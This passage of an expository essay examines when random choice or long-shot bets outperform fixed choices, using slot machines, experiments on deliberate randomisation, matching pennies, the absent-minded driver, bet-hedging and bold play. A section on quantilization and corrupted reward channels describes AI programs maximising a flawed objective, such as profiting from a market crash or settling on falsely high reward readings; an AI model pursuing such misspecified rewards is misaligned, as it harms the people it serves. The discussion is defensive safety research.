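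The two rules treat bad options very differently. When the casino includes the machine that never pays, a player with a 5% floor chooses Known 90% of the time and each of the other two machines 5% of the time. The softmax player chooses New 27% of the time and the machine that never pays 0.2% of the time.

They also differ in whether the player wants to keep randomising. The player with the floor would pay up to 0.005 per play to have it removed, while the player with the entropy bonus would pay to keep randomising. So the floor rationalises the behaviour only if we can say where the floor comes from. A manager may have told the player to test every machine now and then, or the player's finger may slip on one play in ten and land on a button at random. In the second case, the player is a maximiser that didn't choose its randomness.

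### How much does a bonus like this explain?

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, studied a general family of objectives that includes the entropy bonus. The agent maximises

$$\sum_i \left[\,p_i u_i - c(p_i)\,\right],$$

where $c$ is a convex cost that makes it expensive to concentrate probability on one option. The softmax rule comes from $c(p) = \tau p \ln p$, but other costs appear in the literature, including a quadratic one.

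We can't tell these costs apart from choices between a single pair of options. A player with the cost $0.108p^2$ also chooses Known 73% of the time. When the casino adds the machine that never pays, this player ignores it, while the softmax player occasionally tries it.

Choices from several menus provide a stronger test than choices from one. If one cost function applies to every option and every menu, the agent's probabilities must rank any two options the same way wherever both appear. A player who usually prefers Known to New, but usually prefers New to Known when the dud is added, fits no objective in the family. Fudenberg and colleagues extend this condition to longer chains of comparisons, and the extended condition holds exactly when the agent's choices fit an objective in the family. Softmax also requires the ratio between two options' probabilities to stay the same in every menu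 that contains both.

These objectives therefore restrict behaviour more than an indicator utility does, but only if the cost function stays fixed. Fudenberg and colleagues note that if the cost can also depend on the option and the menu, the additive form imposes no restriction. Letting the date count as part of an outcome causes much the same problem.

### Preferring the mixture for its own odds

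An agent can also want to randomise without valuing randomness itself, if it violates the independence axiom by preferring a mixture of two lotteries to either lottery alone. The economist Mark Machina suggested in 1985 that people might sometimes have such preferences. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) developed his idea into a general model of random choice.

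In their model, the agent looks at all the lotteries it could make by mixing the options on offer, and picks the mixture whose final odds it likes best. One kind of preference that can produce mixing multiplies two expected utilities together. Suppose a person is torn between a cautious utility function and an ambitious one:

| Prize | Cautious utility | Ambitious utility |
|---|---|---|
| \$0 | 0 | 0 |
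| \$10 | 8 | 2 |
| \$100 | 10 | 40 |

Getting \$10 for certain scores $8 \times 2 = 16$. A 20% chance of \$100 also scores $2 \times 8 = 16$. If the person tosses a fair coin to choose between them, both expected utilities are 5, and the score is $5 \times 5 = 25$. The person strictly prefers the coin toss because each option is high on the utility where the other is low.

This can't justify choosing New on a single play. Both machines pay either 1 or nothing, and the player believes Known is more likely to pay, so any mixture that includes New is less likely to pay than Known alone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that agents always prefer a lottery that dominates another in this way. An agent in their model therefore never mixes in a dominated option, whereas an agent with an entropy bonus routinely does.

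Their model also predicts violations of Regularity, a condition that most theories of random choice satisfy. Regularity says that taking options off a menu can't make the agent less likely to choose one of those that remain. Suppose the person in the table is also offered a third lottery, with a 50% chance of \$10, a 9% chance of \$100 and a 41% chance of nothing. It is slightly worse than the coin toss, so the person ignores it and takes the certain \$10 half the time. If we then remove the 20% chance of \$100, the person can no longer mix it with the certain \$10, and their best mixture consists mostly of the third lottery. The probability of taking the certain \$10 falls from 50% to about 9%.

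Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, if the agent's preferences are continuous, some violation like this must occur whenever the agent randomises for reasons other than indifference. They argue that such violations needn't be mistakes, because their agent has stable preferences and always picks the best mixture. The agent is a global maximiser over lotteries, but it doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function over prizes.

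### Four explanations for the same 73%

A player's choices can fit the softmax rule perfectly without coming from a liking for variety. At least four quite different kinds of player would choose Known 73% of the time.

The first player's tastes vary from moment to moment. On each play, a random amount is added to the player's valuation of each machine, and the player chooses the machine with the higher total. Economists call this random utility. If the amounts are independent and follow an extreme value distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.13, the player chooses Known 73% of the time. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit Daniel McFadden and John Yellott with proofs from the 1970s that only noise with this distribution produces the softmax rule. They add that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the noise should be distributed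 this way. The player never decides to randomise. Each choice is the best one by the player's tastes at that moment, but no single utility function over payouts explains all the choices.

The second player chooses at random because attention is costly, which is Matějka and McKay's own explanation. The player doesn't know how much the machines pay but can study them before choosing. The cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. Suppose the player knows that one machine averages 0.6 and the other 0.5, but not which is which, and that the cost per unit of entropy is 0.1. A blind guess is worth 0.55. Finding out for certain costs 0.069 and leaves 0.531, which is worse than guessing. The best plan is to study just enough to be right 73% of the time, which costs 0.011 and leaves 0.562.

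Someone who knew the odds would see this player choose the worse machine on 27% of plays, but the player always chooses the machine that looks better on the evidence it was worth collecting. Of the four, this player best fits the idea of a global optimiser, because the objective is ordinary expected payout minus an ordinary cost of collecting evidence, and the randomness is a by-product. This explanation wouldn't work for a player who already knew which machine had the higher average payout.

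Taken literally, the entropy bonus means the third player likes mixing. Fudenberg and colleagues also mention a less exotic interpretation, in which carrying out a choice accurately takes effort and the agent accepts some errors to save effort.

The fourth player is protecting itself against unfavourable changes to the payouts. Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximising reward plus entropy is the same as maximising the worst-case reward against an adversary who can alter the rewards within certain limits. For the two machines, the adversary picks two numbers, $q_K$ and $q_N$, that add up to 1, and must add $-0.1\ln q_K$ to Known's payout and $-0.1\ln q_N$ to New's. The adversary knows the player's probabilities and wants to minimise what the player gets, so it gives the smaller bonus to the machine the player uses more.

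If the player chooses Known 73% of the time, the adversary's best reply is to copy the player's probabilities. That adds 0.031 to Known and 0.131 to New, so each is worth 0.631. The player is then indifferent between the machines, as the linearity argument requires of anyone who randomises. But if the player switched to always choosing Known, the adversary would set $q_K = 1$, and the player would get 0.6 with no bonus.

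This equivalence is exact, but the adversary is strange because it can only hand out bonuses, and its limits follow from the formula for entropy. The result doesn't show that anyone who uses softmax has such an adversary in mind. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) explains in more practical terms that a policy trained with an entropy bonus on one reward function will also do well on sufficiently similar ones. That could matter to a designer who isn't sure the reward is right. Fudenberg and colleagues derive a related result for an agent that is unsure of its own true utility and randomises to guard against a malevolent Nature.

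It matters which explanation is correct. Suppose a friend who knows the machines presses the better button for the player on every play. The inattentive player gains 0.038, because working out which button was better would have taken too much attention. Each of the other three loses 0.031 by their own standards. The first can no longer follow their mood, the third loses the variety and the fourth loses the insurance.

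But the friend can't tell from the original choices which player is which. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that this problem extends well beyond softmax. If information costs can take more general forms, then for any one set of prior beliefs, costly attention can produce the same choice probabilities as any random-utility model that adds noise to each option's value.

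To tell the explanations apart, an observer has to change something, for example by adding a second copy of New and telling the player that it is a copy. Under the ordinary softmax rule, New and its copy together get 42% of the choices and Known falls to 58%. Matějka and McKay's inattentive player ignores the copy, so Known's share stays the same. They also show that adding an option can make an inattentive player more likely to choose an existing one, which can't happen under random utility.

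### Do people randomise on purpose?

Experimenters can also ask people the same question several times in quick succession, which leaves little time for their tastes to change and gives them nothing new to learn. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) did this with choices between lotteries in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*.

Eighty undergraduates in Los Angeles answered ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries based on a four-sided die. In some questions, one lottery was at least as good as the other whatever the die showed. In others, one was clearly better overall, though not on every face, such as 100 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 20 on three faces and 101 on the fourth. Four questions were hard, including a choice between a lottery that paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and one that paid 16, 16, 94 or 94.

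In the first part of the experiment, students answered each question four times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repeats. On one of the four occasions, they could also pay one token (5 cents) to have the computer toss a coin to choose between the lotteries. In a later part, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing from the instructions that the questions would repeat. They got no feedback, and the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random from the two parts combined.

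Paying for only one round removes the usual reason to diversify. Choosing one lottery twice and the other once then amounts to a lottery over the two, with chances of 2/3 and 1/3. An expected-utility maximiser would mix them like this only if they were tied, and should never pay for the coin.

Agranov and Ortoleva found that 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question when the repeats were far apart, and 71% did so when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the switching was on the hard questions. At some point 29% of the students paid for the coin, again mostly on hard questions, though 4% did so on a question where one lottery dominated. When a hard question was repeated in a row, the median student took seven seconds over the first answer and two seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. So it is unlikely that students were rethinking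 the question each time and reaching a different conclusion.

The softmax rule, applied to average winnings, predicts this switching poorly. In one question, students chose between 17 tokens for sure and a lottery that paid 17 or 18. The averages differed by half a token, so softmax predicts a lot of switching, but only 6% of the students switched. In one of the hard questions, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens and 48% switched. Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated individual students' attitudes to risk, and found that differences in expected utility still explained little of the switching.

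The pattern fits Machina's idea better, since people who mix to improve their odds have no reason to choose a dominated lottery. Agranov and Ortoleva classified 61% of the students as behaving in a way that only deliberate randomising could explain. Another 23% switched only when the repeats were far apart, as random utility or simple error would predict, and 6% never switched. Students who made Allais-type choices were also somewhat more likely to switch on repeats in a row (a correlation of 0.22). Some models of deliberate mixing predict this, because in those models the same caution produces both behaviours.

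The 61% figure depends on the assumption that tastes don't change between one question and an identical one a few seconds later. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random-utility model without this assumption could fit the switching. It is harder to explain with such a model why some students paid a token to toss a coin between two lotteries, because taking the better lottery beats paying for the toss under whatever utility function a person has at that moment. But most students never bought the coin, so this evidence applies to a minority.

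People also randomise deliberately when stakes are higher and in choices other than gambles. Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one hard question with stakes ten times higher, and 13 of 26 Caltech students switched answers. In similar tests, 34% switched when choosing between payments at different dates and 42% when dividing money among themselves and others. They also mention German university applicants who had to submit several rankings of universities, knowing that only one would count. A significant fraction submitted contradictory rankings, even when they had no strategic reason to. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the original finding. It reported that people randomised more when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different lotteries, and that task difficulty didn't explain the randomising.

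When Agranov and Ortoleva asked students why they had switched their choice when a question was repeated in a row, 79% of the switchers gave answers that two independent coders classed as deliberate. Many mentioned hedging or diversifying, and one wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Varying the choices would be a sensible way to reduce risk if every round paid out. With only one paid round, it can't raise the average payoff above that of the better lottery. This student may have had a real preference for the mixed odds, or may have been following a habit that usually works well but doesn't help here.

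## When does a random draw or a long shot beat every safe, fixed choice?

A random choice can't have a higher average payoff than the best fixed one if the player remembers its past, nobody is trying to predict it, and its own average is what matters. If any of these conditions fails, tossing a coin can be the best policy. An agent that takes a long shot, by contrast, may be following a fixed rule. Its choice is odd because it accepts a lower average or a bigger risk than it has to.

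### An opponent who predicts the player

In matching pennies, a player and an opponent each lay down a coin at the same moment. The player wins 1 if the coins show different sides and loses 1 if they match. Suppose the opponent knows the player's policy. If the player always shows heads, the opponent does too, and the player loses every round. A more complicated fixed rule, such as "heads on prime-numbered rounds", does no better, because the opponent knows that rule as well.

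Now suppose the player shows heads with probability $q$, and the opponent knows $q$ but can't foresee the individual draws. The opponent's best reply is to show whichever side the player shows more often. The player then wins with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which is highest when $q$ is 1/2. By tossing a fair coin, the player averages 0 per round instead of losing 1.

This is consistent with the linearity of expected utility. If the opponent's choice were fixed, the player's average winnings would be linear in $q$, but the opponent's choice changes when $q$ does. The player's objective is ordinary average winnings. The environment is unusual because it responds to the player's probabilities as well as to the player's actions.

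The best probabilities depend on the stakes, and raising the payoff for an option can, surprisingly, mean that the player should choose it less often. Suppose the player wins 3 instead of 1 when the player shows heads and the opponent shows tails. The opponent now has more reason to show heads, so the player's best policy is to show heads only a third of the time. That earns an average of 1/3 per round whatever the opponent does, while a fair coin guarantees only an average of 0.

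The football captain in the earlier example did best by always aiming left, because the goalkeeper's habits never changed. If the goalkeeper had learned the captain's habits, the captain would never score by always aiming left, but would score half the time by tossing a coin to choose a side.

### A driver who can't tell two exits apart

Randomising can also help when there is no opponent. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

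He can't plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he can't tell which is which. He has only two fixed rules, "always exit" and "always continue", and the better one gets him the motel. But suppose he continues with probability $c$ at each exit, drawing afresh each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, so his expected payoff is

$$4c(1-c) + c^2 = 4c - 3c^2.$$

| Chance of continuing | Disastrous area | Home | Motel | Average payoff |
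|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The best value of $c$ is 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. The payoff isn't linear in $c$ because the driver uses the same probability at both exits. He has to randomise at the exits. If he instead tossed a single coin at the bar to choose between the two fixed rules, he would never get home and would average only 0.5.

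Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can be strictly better for a lone expected-utility maximiser only if the agent has this kind of forgetting, where it can't distinguish two moments that can both occur on the same journey. They credit the result to a 1957 paper by Isbell. If a driver only forgets a traffic report, or which road he took earlier, some fixed rule always does at least as well as any random one.

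The driver maximises an ordinary expected payoff. The case is unusual because he lacks memory, and the random draw is a poor substitute for it. If he could tie a knot in his handkerchief at the first exit, he would get home every time and score 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices. They also mention a reading, again from Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose members act at different times on the same simple instruction. The organisation can benefit from an instruction like "continue two times in three" even if none of its members is forgetful.

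The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he plans to continue at each exit with probability 2/3. Over many journeys he would reach the first exit three times for every two times he reached the second, so when he arrives at an exit he thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it is the first. If he now recalculates the best single probability of continuing from here on, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

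The conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other exit as settled. Continuing past the first exit is then worth $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 4 = 2$, and continuing past the second is worth 1. Continuing now is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$ and exiting now is worth $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, so he has no reason to change his plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, also conclude that the considerations at the bar and on the road are different but not inconsistent. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* gives a more radical response, arguing that we should never describe a decision problem so that one point of choice can come up twice on the same path. Either way, randomising keeps its advantage, because that advantage comes from the calculation at the bar.

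### A family that shares its weather

An organism can have few offspring on average and still belong to a line that does well. Suppose a plant can produce two types of offspring. Type A leaves three offspring in a wet year and none in a dry year. Type B leaves none in a wet year and two in a dry year. The probability of a wet year is 0.6, and every plant in the line gets the same weather.

Type A averages 1.8 offspring and type B 0.8, so a line of only type A has the highest average. It also dies out in the first dry year. It has a 0.6% chance of lasting ten years, but if it does, one plant has 59,049 descendants, which raises the average to 357.

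Now let each offspring be type A with probability $x$ and type B otherwise. In a large line, the numbers multiply by about $3x$ in a wet year and $2(1-x)$ in a dry year. Over many years, 60% of them wet, the typical growth factor per year is

$$(3x)^{0.6}\,(2(1-x))^{0.4}.$$

| Share of type A | Average offspring per plant | Typical growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | Dies out |
| 90% | 1.7 | −5% |
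| 80% | 1.6 | +17% |
| 60% | 1.4 | +30% |
| 50% | 1.3 | +28% |
| 0% | 0.8 | Dies out |

Biologists call this kind of policy bet-hedging. The best share of type A equals the probability of a wet year, even if we replace the 3 and the 2 with other positive numbers. The same probability matching lost the captain goals, but it works for the plants because the whole line has the same weather each year. If each plant had its own independent weather, a large line of type A would grow by 80% a year.

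Exact matching also depends on each type leaving no offspring in its bad years. If type A left one offspring in a dry year instead of none, an all-A line would never die out and would grow faster than any mixture. So we can't assume that an animal that matches probabilities in a laboratory is following a policy that was good for its ancestors. That depends on whether their risks were shared and how bad the bad years were.

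If anything is a maximiser here, it is the line, which maximises the average logarithm of its yearly growth. A type B plant seems to sacrifice itself only if we count offspring by number rather than as a share of the next generation. In a wet year the 60/40 line grows by a factor of 1.8, so a type A plant's three offspring count for $3/1.8$. In a dry year the line shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so a type B plant's two offspring count for $2/0.8$. Weighted by the chances of each kind of weather, both come to 1. Each plant therefore does equally well as either type, and expected utility allows randomising only between equally good options.

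A parent that could make exactly three of every five offspring type A would do as well without a random draw. Drawing at random gives roughly that mixture without any plant's type having to depend on the others' types.

### Drawing from the best tenth

A designer who doesn't fully trust a program's utility function might want the program to choose at random. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises her work, gives the example of a program that must make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. A maximiser would take the most profitable plan even if the profit came from a crash.

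A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top tenth (or some other fraction) of the distribution, and draws one at random from what remains.

Keeping only the top tenth multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most ten. The quantilizer's expected harm from anything the utility function leaves out is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted distribution. Keeping the top hundredth raises the limit to a hundred times. A maximiser has no such limit, because it may put all its probability on an action that people almost never take.

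Suppose there are 100 trading plans, all equally common among human traders, and the program gives them scores from 1 to 100. The plans can also do hidden damage totalling 50, but nobody knows how it is divided among them. The worst case for any draw is that a single plan the program might choose does all 50.

| The program draws from | Average score | Expected damage in the worst case | Guaranteed average |
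|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 plans | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| The top 10 | 95.5 | 5 | 90.5 |
| The top 2 | 99.5 | 25 | 74.5 |
| The top plan only | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The maximiser's guarantee is no better than that of a program that copies a random trader. Drawing from the top ten is the best policy by this standard. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor proved a general version of this result. If we limit how much a policy may raise the probability of any action, quantilizing gives the highest expected utility within that limit. The reasoning is the same as for the player who had to give each slot machine at least a 5% chance, except that each action has a maximum probability instead of a minimum.

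The program scores 4.5 points lower on its own utility function than it would by taking the top plan. But the policy is optimal for the designer, who cares about the score minus the damage and wants a guarantee that holds wherever the damage is.

Whether the designer should want this depends on what kind of damage is possible. If no single plan could do more than 3 points of damage, the top plan would guarantee 97 and the top ten only 92.5, so the program should maximise. But if human traders do some huge unseen harm and also some huge unseen good that offsets it, a program that takes only the top tenth might keep the harm and lose the good. *When to use quantilization* recommends copying the trusted distribution exactly in that case.

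*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to a program whose reward readings may be wrong in some situations. The program visits every situation, lists those with a reading above some threshold, and settles in one of them at random. If 100 situations show a reward of at least 0.9 and at most five of those readings are false, the program's true reward averages at least 0.855, even if the situations with false readings are worth 0. A program that picks the situation with the highest reading may well settle in one of those five.

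*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It also raises the questions of where the trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the fraction. In the trading example, the visible score keeps rising as the program draws from fewer plans, while the guarantee falls from 90.5 to 50. A designer who judged by the score would keep narrowing the draw until something went wrong. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits multiply across draws, so a program that draws from the top tenth twenty times can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{20}$ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

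### Can a good enough reasoner do without randomness?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that randomness never helps in itself, and that when it seems to, something else is going badly wrong. His main example, in *Worse Than Random* (2008), is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A thief who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never get in, and would do much better to enter combinations at random. Trying the combinations in order is better still. It takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000, whereas random entry takes 160,000 on average and has a 37% chance of not opening the lock within that many.

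The random thief does better than the stubborn one only because a combination that has failed will fail again. A thief who knows this can avoid repeating combinations. Yudkowsky's general principle is that whenever we know enough to see that randomising would improve a fixed rule, we can use that knowledge to find a better fixed rule. He allows exceptions for opponents who anticipate our choices, and for cases where using all our knowledge would take more computing than it is worth.

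He tried the principle on a harder case in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). A program combines yes-or-no predictions from $n$ experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves that weight whenever the expert is wrong. The fixed version predicts the answer with the greater total weight behind it. The random version predicts yes with probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes, which looks much like probability matching.

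If the best of $n$ experts makes $m$ mistakes, the fixed version of the program makes at most $2.41(m + \log_2 n)$, and the random version makes at most $1.39m + 2\ln n$ on average. With 16 experts and 10 mistakes by the best one, the limits are about 34 and 19. These proven limits seem to favour randomising, even though both versions learn exactly the same things.

Yudkowsky explains that both limits have to hold for every possible sequence of events, including one an enemy designed to fool the program. The enemy can work out in advance what the fixed version will predict, but the proof assumes it can't see the random version's draws. If the enemy had a copy of the random numbers, the better limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky predicted that the fixed version would do better on ordinary problems, where nobody is designing the sequence. One reader of the post simulated a set of independent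 experts and found that the fixed version did do better. Both versions also made far fewer mistakes than their limits allowed, so comparing the limits doesn't help much in choosing between the programs.

Replying in the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that if we have a definite probability for each problem we might face, some fixed rule is at least as good as any random one. But he pointed out that programmers usually have very little idea what inputs their programs will get, and want the programs to work anyway.

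In one of his examples, a program is given a string of a million 0s and 1s. Exactly a quarter of the digits are 1s, all in the same half of the string, and the program has to find out whether that is the left half or the right. For any fixed order of inspection, there is a string on which the program reads 250,000 zeros and still can't answer. A program that inspects digits at random has a 1/4 chance of finding a 1 each time, and a single 1 shows which half they are all in. It needs about four looks on average, whatever the string.

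Some readers complained that Aaronson was comparing one program's worst case with another's average. The complaint has some merit, because if the strings are random, a fixed rule that alternates between the two halves needs about 3.5 looks on average, slightly better than choosing at random. But the random program's average is taken over its own draws, not over the strings. A fixed-order program will do badly again and again if the strings it is given happen to be bad for its order, and this can't happen to the random program.

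Yudkowsky suggested that computer scientists should stop saying "in the worst case" and instead say they are assuming a superintelligent enemy who knows everything about the program's state except its random numbers. Aaronson answered that computer scientists don't literally believe in this enemy, but just don't presume to know which problems their programs will face. When Yudkowsky wrote that we should work with our probability distribution once we know what it is, Aaronson objected that knowing it is an enormous requirement.

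Bad inputs can be common without anyone intending them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* compares its random choice to Quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly picking an item and dividing the rest into those that come before it and those that come after. If the program always picks the first item, a list of 1,000 items that is already in order, which is a common input, takes 499,500 comparisons. If it picks at random, any list of that length takes about 11,000 on average. Yudkowsky could fairly say that someone who knows this should pick the middle item, but then some other arrangement will be bad, and the programmer may not know how common that one is.

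Yudkowsky seems to be right about an agent with definite beliefs, a perfect memory and plenty of time to compute, as long as nobody is trying to predict it. The absent-minded driver isn't such an agent, and neither is a programmer who can't assign probabilities to the inputs. If the programmer adopted some probabilities anyway, a fixed rule would be optimal by those probabilities. But the programmer would lose the guarantee for every input, which may have been the goal.

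We also don't know how much computing time an agent with a limited supply can save by using randomness. Most computer scientists expect that a fixed program can replace any random one without being drastically slower, though Aaronson notes that nobody is close to proving it. He says he too likes to look for fixed replacements, but finding them is hard work and isn't always possible.

ARC, an AI research organisation, describes its recent attempt to do this for neural networks in *Competing with sampling*. The obvious way to find out how often a network produces a disastrous output is to run it on random inputs and count the disasters. If a disaster requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, this would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in all, and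 multiply them.

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure short enough for a method that uses it, without random sampling, to do as well as sampling in the same time. ARC calls this the "matching sampling principle". It hasn't proved the conjecture, and even if such explanations exist, people might not be able to find them. ARC has methods that match sampling on some simpler problems, and has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random settings.

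### Long shots at a target

An agent that takes a long shot doesn't need to randomise its choice, because the outcome already depends on chance. Its objective may be ordinary expected utility, with a utility function that jumps at some point.

Suppose a gambler has \$25 and needs \$100 by morning. Any smaller sum is useless, so \$100 has a utility of 1 and anything less has a utility of 0. The gambler can only get the money by betting on red at a roulette wheel where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. A winning bet earns a profit equal to the stake, so on average the gambler loses a nineteenth of each dollar bet.

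A cautious person who bets \$1 at a time succeeds about once in 2,900 attempts. The best policy, which mathematicians call bold play, is to bet everything, or just enough to reach \$100 if that is less. The gambler bets all \$25 and, after a win, all \$50, so the chance of success is $(18/38)^2$, or about 22%.

| Policy | Chance of reaching \$100 |
|---|---|
| Keep the \$25 | 0% |
| Bet \$1 at a time | 0.03% |
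| Bet \$5 at a time | 9.6% |
| Bet \$25 at a time | 21.2% |
| Bold play | 22.4% |

We can see why from the average loss. A gambler who plays until they have either \$100 or nothing ends with an average of \$100 times their chance of success. That average also equals the original \$25 minus a nineteenth of the average total staked, so the gambler who stakes least on average has the best chance. Bold play stakes about \$49 on average, while betting \$1 at a time stakes about \$474. Each small bet risks less, but the gambler has to make so many of them that the casino's advantage makes losing everything almost certain.

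An onlooker who assumed the gambler wanted to maximise average winnings would call every one of these bets a mistake, and would call bold play the most reckless. But keeping the \$25 is the only policy in the table that is certain to miss the target.

A hungry animal can be in the same position. Suppose a small bird needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One patch reliably provides 8 units. Another provides 12 units half the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages only 6. The bird will certainly die if it chooses the reliable patch, but has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the risky one. If it needed only 7 units, it should choose the reliable patch. A bird that maximises its chance of survival will therefore look cautious on some days and reckless on others, even though its objective stays the same.

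Students face a milder version of this choice when they don't know the answer to an exam question. If a question has four options and there is no penalty for a wrong answer, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing, so the student should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a third of a mark, a blind guess earns zero on average, the same as a blank. If the student can then rule out one option, guessing among the other three earns a ninth of a mark on average, so it is worthwhile again.

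If a wrong answer loses half a mark, a blind guess on a four-option question loses an eighth of a mark on average, so a student who wants the highest average score should leave the question blank. But suppose the student is certain to have 48 marks, needs 50 to pass, and has five questions left. Leaving them all blank means failing. Guessing all five reaches 50 if at least three guesses are right, which has a chance of about 10%. Guessing only two gives a chance of about 6%, because both must be right. To have the best chance of passing, the student should guess all five, although each guess lowers the expected score.

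If each option is equally likely to be correct, the student has the same chances whether they guess by rolling a die or by always choosing C. Rolling a die would help only if the examiner had expected the student to choose C and avoided putting correct answers there. The benefit comes from taking the risk, which the student can do just as well by following a fixed rule.

### Keeping the best of several tries

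A long shot can also win when the agent makes several attempts and keeps only the best result. An inventor who needs one working design doesn't care about the average quality of the drafts, and the same applies to a computer program that engineers score on the best of several attempts.

Suppose each attempt is either safe, worth 0.6 for certain, or a long shot, with a 0.3 chance of being worth 1 and otherwise worth nothing. On a single attempt, the safe option is worth twice as much on average. But when only the best result counts, repeating the safe option adds nothing, because the best of ten is still 0.6. If the long shots succeed or fail independently, the best of $k$ of them is worth $1 - 0.7^k$ on average.

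| Attempts | All safe | All long shots | One safe, the rest long shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

An agent that must use the same option every time should choose the long shot if it has three or more attempts. An agent that can vary its options should make exactly one safe attempt and take long shots from the second attempt on, however many attempts it makes. One result of 0.6 is useful in case the long shots fail, but a second adds nothing.

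One student in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment hoped to earn more tokens with "varied options". This would have made sense if the experimenters had paid each student for their best round instead of a random one.

The advantage also depends on the attempts being independent. If ten drafts all rely on the same doubtful idea, they will succeed or fail together, and the best of them is worth only 0.3, the same as one long shot. The inventor does better to base each draft on a different idea, even if some of the ideas are a little less promising than the first.

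## Is exploration a departure from optimal choice or a part of it?

A player with one play left who chooses New gives up 0.1 payouts on average and gets nothing in return, but a player with four plays left does best to choose New first. Both players care only about the number of payouts, so under the same utility function exploration can be a mistake or a part of optimal choice, depending on how many choices we evaluate together.

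### Working back from the last play

We can find the best policy for several plays by starting with the last one, when the player can no longer use anything they learn, and working backwards. Economists and engineers call this backward induction.

The player initially considers every payout rate for New equally likely. After $w$ payouts in $n$ plays of New, the player should assign probability $(w+1)/(n+2)$ to a payout on the next play. That is 2/3 after one payout, 1/3 after one loss, 3/4 after two payouts and 1/2 after one of each.

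Suppose three plays remain and the player starts with New.

1. If New doesn't pay, its average falls to 1/3. The best continuation is Known twice, worth 1.2.
2. If New pays, its average rises to 2/3, so the player plays it again. The last play is then worth 3/4 if New has paid twice. If it hasn't, the player moves to Known for 0.6. The last two plays together are worth $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac34 + \tfrac13 \times 0.6 = 1.367$.
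3. Starting with New is therefore worth $0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 1.2 + \tfrac12 \times 1.367 = 1.783$.

Playing Known three times is worth 1.8, so New isn't quite worth trying. With one more play, it is.

| Plays left | Known first | New first | Cost of trying New | Value of what the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.133 | 0.1 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 1.800 | 1.783 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
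| 4 | 2.400 | 2.433 | 0.1 | 0.133 |

The last column is the value of information, which is how much, on average, the result of the first play improves the player's later choices. Information is valuable only if it could change a later choice. When New fails to pay, the player switches to Known, which they would have played anyway, and gains nothing from the information. All the value comes from the half of cases in which New pays and the player stays with it. The player gives up the same amount in every row by trying New first, but a longer future gives them more opportunities to use the result.

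With four plays, the best policy is to stay with New until it first fails to pay and then move to Known. With two plays, this policy isn't optimal for any utility function over the number of payouts, except a constant one. An onlooker who judged each play separately might think the player likes novelty, but the player only wants payouts and has time to use what they learn.

### Beliefs as positions

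In Elster's indirect strategies, an agent takes a step back to get to a position from which it can reach something better. Playing New fits this description because we can treat beliefs as positions. The player ends up in the same casino with the same machines, but with different beliefs.

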